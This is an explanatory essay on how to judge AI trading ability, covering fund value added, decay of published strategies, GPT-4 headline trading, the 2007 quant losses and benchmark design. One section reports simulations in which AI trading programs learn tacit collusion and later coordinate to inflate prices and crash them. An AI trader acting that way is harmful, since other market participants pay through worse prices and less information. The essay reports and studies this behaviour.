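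Nobody can add money to a contest account mid-season, so its percentage return is closer to a manager's return on the first dollar. For a successful AI fund that is open to the public, an ordinary return after fees would be weak evidence of how well the AI picks investments.

### Measuring skill in dollars

If skill shows in the amount of money earned, it makes sense to measure it that way. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, define a fund's value added as:

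value added = (return before fees − return of benchmark portfolio) × money in the fund

By this measure, a manager who beats the benchmark portfolio by 1% on $10 billion adds $100 million, and one who beats it by 10% on $1 million adds $100,000. Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, beat the benchmark by 2% a month in his first five years, on average assets of about $40 million. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to more than $10 billion, so the value he added rose from under $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

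Berk and van Binsbergen compared American mutual funds with the index funds that investors could have bought from Vanguard at the time. The average fund added about $3.2 million in value a year, and differences between funds lasted up to ten years, much longer than earlier studies had found using percentage returns. About half of this value came from diversification and the rest from choosing investments and timing the market. The fees a fund collected predicted its future value added better than its past value added did, which suggests that investors know something about managers beyond their records.

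Luck also affects value added. If a $10 billion fund typically ends the year 5% above or below its benchmark portfolio by chance, luck alone raises or lowers its value added by about $500 million. In a contest where every model starts with $10,000, value added ranks the models in the same order as their returns above the benchmark portfolio, so it doesn't improve the comparison. Measuring how much a model could earn with more capital would require a test in which it trades with more.

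### What happens to published strategies

A trading strategy loses value when others learn about it, and publication in an academic journal gives a date when many people do. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 characteristics that published research had linked to later stock returns, such as a company's size or recent performance. For most characteristics, they measured the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest values and selling short the fifth with the lowest, or the reverse if stocks with low values had done better.

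The strategies returned an average of 0.58% a month over the period the original researchers had studied, 0.40% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.26% after publication. Adjusted for differences between the strategies, returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third than in the first.

The 26% fall is an upper limit on how much of the original return came from luck and data snooping, because some traders probably learned of the research before it was published. Traders copying the published strategies therefore account for at least 32 percentage points of the total fall. Other evidence also supports copying as the explanation. Returns after publication were lower for strategies that used stocks that are cheap and safe to trade, where copying is easiest. Trading in the stocks also increased after publication, and each strategy's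 returns became more correlated with those of other published strategies.

Some of the return survived, and not every strategy's return shrank. McLean and Pontiff mention that the advantage of buying recent winners grew after a 1993 paper described it. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much strategies' Sharpe ratios fell, with larger falls for more recently published strategies. More competition would produce that pattern, but so would more data snooping by researchers.

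An AI model trained to trade using journals and textbooks has probably learned most of these 97 strategies, but so have its rivals. Even if it applies them well, its returns are likely to be closer to the 0.26% than the 0.58%.

### Trading on news with GPT-4

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, updated October 2025) is the best-known test of whether language models reduce their own trading profits. The researchers gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They then simulated buying shares on good news, selling them short on bad news, and closing each position by the end of the next trading session.

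GPT-4 could read headlines with some subtlety. When the insurer Cigna stopped trying to buy its rival Humana and announced plans to buy back its own shares, commercial software rated the headline as good for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad, since Humana's shareholders would lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy for trading on news released outside trading hours made 0.34% a day before costs. They used the same version of GPT-4 throughout, with training data ending in September 2021, but the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell in every period. The margins below follow from the square-root rule.

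| Period | Sharpe ratio | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | ±3.9 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | ±2.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | ±2.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | ±3.0 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang consider this decline "suggestive evidence" that traders' use of language models made prices more accurate. The timing doesn't fit well, because the largest drop came between 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The margins of error are wide enough that the whole decline from 2022 onwards could be chance. The model's knowledge was also increasingly out of date, so it may have understood the companies of 2024 less well than those of 2021.

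Lopez-Lira and Tang's comparison of different kinds of news is better evidence that competition limits profit. For each topic, they multiplied GPT-4's score by the share price movement, once for the immediate reaction and once for the following day. A trader who sees the headline only after its release can profit from the later movement but not the immediate one.

| Topic | Immediate reaction | Movement afterwards |
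|---|---|---|
| Earnings and revenue reports | 3.37% | −0.05% |
| Clinical trial results | 3.09% | −0.11% |
| Healthcare conference presentations | 1.04% | +0.34% |
| Share trades by company insiders | 0.71% | +0.26% |

GPT-4 read earnings reports very well but would have made nothing by trading on them, because other traders had already moved the price. It could profit from conference presentations and insider trades because prices adjusted to them more slowly. A test that scored GPT-4 only on its profits from earnings news would have wrongly suggested that it read the reports badly.

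Better models earned more when they faced the same market. GPT-4's strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over the whole period, compared with 1.66 for GPT-3.5, and the most basic models had negative ratios. To explain this, Lopez-Lira and Tang propose that a model's trades make money only if its quality passes a threshold, which is higher when more of the other traders read the news carefully. GPT-4 passed it before costs, but trading costs of 0.2% for each purchase and sale would have eliminated the profit.

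### Crowding and the losses of August 2007

Traders with the same positions share a shrinking profit, and if one of them has to sell, the others lose money too.

During the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares suffered the largest losses in their history, although the market as a whole had no comparable fall. Khandani and Lo quote the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, which ran some of these funds, as describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one move of that size would essentially never happen. The funds' risk estimates evidently didn't allow for many similar funds selling at once.

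The fund managers had mostly chosen shares by similar methods and borrowed heavily. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own capital holds $400 million of shares and has sold short another $400 million, so its positions total eight times its capital. Another fund needs cash and closes the same positions, which pushes the shares the first fund holds down by 2% and the shares it has sold short up by 2%. The first fund loses $16 million. To get back to eight times its remaining $84 million, it has to close $128 million of positions, which moves prices further and causes losses at a third fund.

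In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) looked for signs of such a chain by simulating portfolios that used five common ways of ranking shares. They found that funds had been reducing positions since July, with a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. In another simulation, a simple market maker was profitable before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. They infer that real market makers withdrew from the market starting on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for the shares that funds were selling. This evidence is indirect, because hedge funds don't publish their positions, but it fits the timing well.

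A fund's returns before August 2007 didn't show how many other funds held the same positions. An AI trader's returns may not show this either, and there are reasons to expect AI traders to crowd into the same positions. In the World Cup test, four models from different companies favoured the same outcome in 92% of matches. Lopez-Lira (2025) warns in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* that agents built on similar models may respond to the same events in the same way. In his simulated stock market, LLM agents were told to act as, for example, value investors, trend followers or market makers. They followed their instructions even when this lost them money, so an agent told to follow a crowded strategy might not leave it. He also points out that the best prompt depends on other traders' prompts, so a prompt that made money last year may fail once it becomes popular.

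### Profits from competing less

The traders in the first example would all make more if they all bought less. Two traders who each buy 4 million shares make $160,000 each. If each bought 3 million instead, the price would rise by only 6 cents and they would make $180,000 each. But if one then bought 4.5 million, that trader would make $202,500 and the other's profit would fall to $135,000. The chance to profit this way normally keeps traders competing.

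In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that trading programs can learn to trade less aggressively without any agreement or communication. Their simulated traders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that earned the highest rewards. These traders made higher profits than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

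When there is little random trading in the market, the programs learn to use the price as a trigger. Each holds back as long as the price moves no more than expected. If it moves more, someone has probably traded aggressively, and the others respond by trading aggressively too, so the program that did it first loses more profit than it gains.

When there is a lot of random trading, the programs can't identify who caused a price movement, but they still compete less because they learn badly. Suppose an aggressive order either makes $60 or loses $40, with equal chances, and a cautious order always makes $6. The aggressive order earns more on average, at $10. But a program that tries it once and loses $40 may switch to cautious orders and never try again, so it never learns that aggressive orders earn more. A program that wins $60 keeps placing aggressive orders, but a run of losses can later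 make it switch too. Over time, most of the programs become cautious, and they all earn more because there is less competition. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that the programs' lack of aggression is good for them in the long run.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton study itself denies any agreement or intent. His objection is fair and matters for the law, but it doesn't change where the profits come from. According to Goldstein (2026), the other people in such a market pay for them, because trading becomes harder and prices contain less information. In a follow-up study, programs that can plan ahead learned to push prices up together and then sell together, causing a crash.

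Nobody has shown that AI traders do this in real markets. The simulated traders were much simpler than language models, and an outsider who traded aggressively could take some of their profits. But the simulations provide an exception to the usual interpretation of trading profits, since a group of AI traders could all make money partly because none of them had learned to trade well.

### The arguments from silence

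If AI could pick winning stocks, one might expect somebody to be getting rich from it already. Elm Wealth quotes Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine as saying, "If ChatGPT knew what stocks would go up, it would be managing Renaissance," a reference to Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful hedge funds in history.

Millions of people can use ChatGPT, so if it identified an underpriced share, many of them could buy it and the opportunity would soon be gone. Elm Wealth likewise says that traders quickly remove any freely available edge. This is a good reason not to expect to get rich by asking a public chatbot for share tips, but a weaker reason to doubt the chatbot's ability. A public model could be an excellent analyst and still give Renaissance nothing that its competitors don't already have.

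The silence may also be due to secrecy, since Alexander Izydorczyk expects anyone with a working system to keep quiet about it. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* adds that hedge funds are almost certainly already using language models to speed up their research, and have good reason to say less about this than about their office chatbots. It argues that the public experiments are a poor guide to what such funds can do. Professional trading combines research on signals, portfolio construction and the control of trading costs, and firms never publish many of the practical techniques, so an AI agent that can write the code for a good strategy may not be able to find out what the code should do. Outsiders might still succeed with AI trading before established funds do, because those funds are slow to abandon methods that have worked.

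The secrecy argument explains why silence is weak evidence against successful AI traders, but it isn't evidence that they exist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm has an AI system with a lasting edge. If such a firm would stay hidden 90% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to 47%. If it would stay hidden 40% of the time, the estimate should fall to 29%.

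Published trading results are also a biased sample, because people have little reason to announce their losses and sellers of trading bots have a strong incentive to announce a good month. Academics are an exception, because publishing is their job. Lopez-Lira, whose slides list $50 million in deployed strategies that use language models, said in an interview for i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* that the basic version of the headline strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets. If other traders copied it, some presumably made money before it stopped working, and most never published a result.

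## Test designs that separate a model's ability from its circumstances

Outsiders can't see how a secretive fund makes its money, but the organisers of a test can give every model the same capital, data, fees and software. If they do, none of these can explain why one model earned more than another.

Published studies rarely give enough detail to rule out such explanations. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies and found that none fully reported when its information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, the trading costs, or how they chose the version they tested. FinMem's designers, for example, chose the agent's risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test period. Xu and colleagues picked the 18 studies by hand, so this finding may not hold for the whole field.

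### Swapping one thing at a time

A trading test built to measure the model could run like this:

1. Before the first trade, the organisers publish the measure they will use, the number of runs and the date on which the test ends.
2. Every model gets the same starting capital, the same data at the same times and the same harness. All orders fill at a fixed later moment, such as the next morning's opening price, so a fast model gains nothing from its speed.
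3. At each decision, the model gives its forecasts first and then the stakes it wants. The software records both, along with the orders it actually sends.
4. Each model trades the whole period several times, alongside some simple control traders.
5. The organisers then keep one model fixed and run it in other harnesses over the same days.
6. They publish every run, including the failed ones.

Wang's benchmark already does much to separate a model's ability from its circumstances. Its agents decide after every fifth market close. The software fills their orders at the next opening price and charges for each trade. Anyone can recompute the scores from the stored records without calling the model again.

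The benchmark also checks for leaks by replaying the model's recorded replies in copies of the market where random prices and headlines replace everything after a chosen day. If this changes anything the agent saw up to that day, information from the future must have reached it. Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks. It caught all of them when the chosen days were decision days, but a version with fixed days missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

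Deducting trading costs can change a result a lot. Xu and colleagues cite a rerun of TradingAgents on five stocks in which these costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. The organisers should separately report the cost of running the model, because its effect depends on the size of the account. A model that costs $1 per decision and decides every trading day uses up 2.5% of a $10,000 account in a year, but 0.025% of a $1 million account.

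McMurray's *Claude has the best sharpe ratio in AI* describes a recent backtest in which the researchers Hou, Song and Gao ran 11 model configurations in the same harness, changing only the model. Each configuration ran a team of agents, twelve of which analysed data while eight argued over the decision. The teams traded seven large technology stocks for one week of every month from 2021 to 2025. A control portfolio that held equal amounts of all seven in those weeks, and cash the rest of the time, gained 3.56% a year. Before trading costs, only Gemini (4.65%), Claude (4.58%) and GLM beat it. Qwen and GPT-6 Astra lost money.

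Claude had the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.716, compared with an average of 0.27. Over five years, Claude's ratio gives a t-statistic of 0.716 × √5 = 1.6. The best of 11 independent traders with no skill would average about the same. McMurray calls the ratio well below par because hedge funds generally look for 1.5 or more. But the agents were in the market for only about 12 weeks a year. If the ratio counts the idle weeks, a trader who did equally well in all 52 weeks would have a ratio about twice as high.

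Even a long test of this kind ranks the models only inside one harness. Suppose two models have these true average returns:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +6% | +2% | +4% |
| Model B | +3% | +5% | +4% |

Model A would rank first in harness 1 and model B in harness 2, although neither is better overall. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving each model the same budget to adapt the harness on practice data and allowing no changes once the test begins.

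According to ThinkAdvisor, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that LLMs "can't really make money by themselves" and need a very sophisticated harness and data platform to have a chance. Nof1's business is a system for building trading agents, so Azhang has an interest in this being true. Running the same model in different harnesses would test his claim. KellyBench made one such swap, putting Claude in Anthropic's own harness, and it did not help.

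Changing one part of the harness can show why an agent earned what it did. When Wang removed two models' headlines, or replaced them with headlines about a different company, the models earned as much as before. The agents did respond to the news, since every model that traded more than a few times tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news scores. But those scores had almost no correlation (0.004) with the stocks' returns relative to the market over the next five days. The harness calculated the scores from a list of positive and negative words, so a closer reading of the headlines might have found more useful information. An agent would have had to act on it quickly, because Wang could measure no further price movement from a headline an hour after it appeared.

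If the organisers record forecasts, stakes and orders separately, they can also recalculate the result after the test with different stakes or orders. Suppose a model's account lost 5%. The records show that it would have lost 3% if the software had placed every order as the model intended, and that the model's forecasts would have gained 4% under a standard staking rule. The forecasts added 4 percentage points, the model's choice of stakes cost 7, and order errors cost 2. This assumes that the account is too small to move prices.

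### Control traders

Some controls are easy to build. A portfolio that buys equal amounts of every available asset and holds them shows what anyone could have earned without choosing among assets. A fixed rule, such as buying whatever has recently risen, shows what a few lines of code could have earned. In a prediction market, the natural control is a forecaster whose forecast always equals the market price and who therefore never trades.

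A random trader takes more care to design, because it should differ from the model only in which stocks it picks. If the model buys $1,000 of one bank's shares on a Monday and sells them on Friday, the random trader buys $1,000 of another bank's shares on the same Monday, sells them on the same Friday and pays the same fees. Software can repeat this thousands of times and count how many random traders the model beat. Both choose from the same list of stocks, so a list of today's most successful companies gives neither an advantage over the other.

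Wang scored every buy and sell this way. The average run's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill. Wang concludes that the decisions were no better than chance.

This random trader copies the model's timing and choice of sector, so comparing the two doesn't measure the value of leaving the market before a crash or moving into energy before oil prices rise. Measuring that requires other random traders that also pick their dates or sectors at random.

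### How long a fair comparison takes

Models that trade the same assets on the same days share much of their luck. When the market falls, both lose, and the gap between them may hardly change. For two models with equal volatility:

volatility of the difference = volatility × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

Suppose each model has an annual volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between them then has a volatility of 20% × √0.4 = 12.65%. If one model is truly better by 5 percentage points a year, the difference reaches an expected t-statistic of 2 after:

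years = (2 × 12.65 ÷ 5)² ≈ 26

| Correlation between the models | Volatility of the difference | Years to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3% | 128 |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 12.6% | 26 |
| 0.95 | 6.3% | 6 |

Running the models side by side therefore shortens the test by about a century, but it is still far too long. After 26 years, the better model would have only a 50% chance of passing, and an 80% chance would take about 50 years. The time in the last row is shorter, but two models with a correlation of 0.95 hold nearly the same investments, so one is unlikely to beat the other by 5 points a year. Xu and colleagues could establish the length of ten studies that used real market prices, and eight of those had no continuous test as long as a year.

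Many small, unrelated bets shorten the test much more. Suppose two models each start with $10,000 and bet $12.50 at even odds on the same 1,000 unrelated events in a year. Model A picks the right side 53% of the time and model B 51%. They make the same bet on 900 of the events, so their results there are identical. Of the other 100, A wins 60 on average and B wins 40. Each of these 100 bets moves the gap between them by $25, so A finishes ahead by an average of 20 × $25 = $500, or 5% of the starting capital. Luck typically moves the gap by √100 × $25 = $250. For the same 5-point gap, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after one year instead of 26 years.

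If the models disagreed on half the events instead of a tenth, detecting the same difference in accuracy would take about 5,000 events. The events must also be unrelated to each other, which is nearly true of a thousand football matches.

A model's own randomness also affects its results. Xu and colleagues require at least three complete runs per study. If a single run typically lands 4.6 points from the model's average, as in Wang's paired runs, the difference between two models still varies randomly by about 3.8 points with three runs of each, and by 2.1 points with ten. If six identical models each ran once, the best would beat the worst by about 12 points on average. The gap between the best and worst of the six models in Wang's 2026 test was smaller, at 8.7 points.

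*AlphaForgeBench* avoids some of this noise by asking each model to write a trading strategy as a program, which makes the same trades every time it runs on the same data. The model may still write a different program on each attempt, and the test no longer shows how the model would react to events as they happen.

The organisers also need to set the end date in advance, because a lead can appear and vanish by chance, as DeepSeek's did in the last three days of Alpha Arena's first season. If they check the results ten times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the difference between two equally good models is significant at the usual 5% level, they will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time. Repeating the runs doesn't correct for stopping this way, or for choosing the best of many prompts.

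### Tests that grade the work

GPT-6 Astra lost money in the technology-stock backtest, but McMurray quotes Annanay Kapila, a former Tower Research trader, as having "never seen any model be able to do quant research as well as Astra". Quant research means using statistics and programs to find trading strategies. A model could be very good at that and still poor at choosing among seven stocks once a month. Evaluators could grade the research directly instead of guessing its quality from an account balance.

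Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports two tests of trading skills. In one, Optiver trader Quintin Brown gave language models the exam that the trading firm sets its interns. The median intern scored 61%, and the models were broadly comparable, with newer ones doing better than older ones. The models handled most of the mathematics and theory but made more mistakes on complicated questions, such as how to set prices around an election. The exam has 88 questions and Claude beat most of the interns, according to the headline of an earlier eFinancialCareers story. With that many questions, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, so a single sitting can separate a model that would average 60% from one that would average 80%.

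Brown also gave the models a simulation meant for traders with six months' experience. The newer models again beat the older ones, but they did worse than Optiver's traders. Optiver lists faults that an account balance would not have shown. Suppose a model values a contract at $50 and offers to sell it at $52. If a trader who the model believes is well informed buys it, that suggests the contract is worth more, and the model should raise its prices. The models often made one such adjustment, traded on it, and then failed to adjust again when more information arrived. They sometimes identified an informed trader correctly and still traded with them at prices that implied a loss.

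Optiver also found that the models traded too little when they had an edge, while the models in Elm Wealth's front-page game took far too much risk. The two tests used different markets and instructions, so both findings could be right, but neither is good evidence that language models in general trade too cautiously or take too much risk.

The research firm SemiAnalysis launched a broader test in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose 11 fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including quantitative trading, chip design and law. A company called Third Moment supplied the trading tasks, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model at quantitative trading and also had the highest overall score, 12.0%. Newer models soon passed it overall. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases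 on GDPx*, gave these overall scores on 26 November:

| Model | GDPx score, all fields |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% |

The overall scores cover other fields as well as trading. Safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers their overall scores. At launch, GPT-6 Astra came third overall but first in materials science and AI research. The trading score is also based on few tasks. The 206 tasks average about 19 per field, so if trading has an average share, solving one more would raise a model's trading score by about 5 points.

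Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, tests whether models can predict company earnings. Ten models receive the same company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of earnings calls and economic data, and each can make up to ten web searches. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time for the fourth quarter of 2025, the best result to that point. The firm's head, Doug Clinton, says the models tend to improve with every release.

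Clinton's firm runs a fund driven by language models, so it benefits commercially when they appear to forecast well. The 68% is also the best of ten scores. It needs a control because companies beat analysts' forecasts more often than they miss them, so a forecaster who always predicted good news might also score well above 50%. Even a correct forecast may earn nothing if other traders have already moved the price, as Lopez-Lira and Tang found with GPT-4's judgements of earnings headlines.

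*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests an even smaller part of an investor's job, sorting through documents to find information that matters for a decision. The work comes from AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater, in collaboration with the AI company Thinking Machines. A model trained on experts' answers did better than leading general models and cost much less to run. However, the test measures agreement with Bridgewater's experts, so a model would lose marks for noticing something the experts had missed.

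### Exams against markets

Markets appealed to testers because nobody can memorise next week's prices and the other traders keep adapting. A trading exam can lose both advantages. Nof1's complaint that test questions end up in training data applies to it too. Keeping the questions secret helps, but outsiders then cannot check whether they are fair.

Grady and colleagues object to fixed tasks for a different reason. Shares, unlike chess pieces, can start to behave differently when market conditions change, and a fixed task can't show whether a model would notice. They want evaluators to build complex worlds in which agents have to learn from experience.

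Optiver's results also support the objection. The models would have received full marks on an exam that tested only whether they could explain that a trader should act on an edge, but they often didn't act on one themselves.

A well-designed exam can keep some of the advantages of live trading. A simulated market can include opponents who respond to the model's prices. Intelligent Alpha asks about results that companies have not yet announced, so no model can have read the answers in training. Entrants can game a profit ranking too, for example by betting against the others only to improve their chance of finishing first.

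Evaluators can report both a direct assessment of ability and a profit figure. KellyBench, for example, reports an expert grade for each strategy beside its profit. The two results should stay separate, because combining them adds the luck in the profits to the measure of ability. Suppose an exam measures ability perfectly and the models' returns over 17 days are pure luck. If the organisers rescale both to the same spread and average them, half of the variation in the combined score will come from luck.

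Profit can also show whether an exam measures skills that traders need. If models with high marks earned no more than models with low marks over thousands of unrelated bets, the exam would need to be replaced. A contest as short as Alpha Arena's first season has far too few trades to test this.
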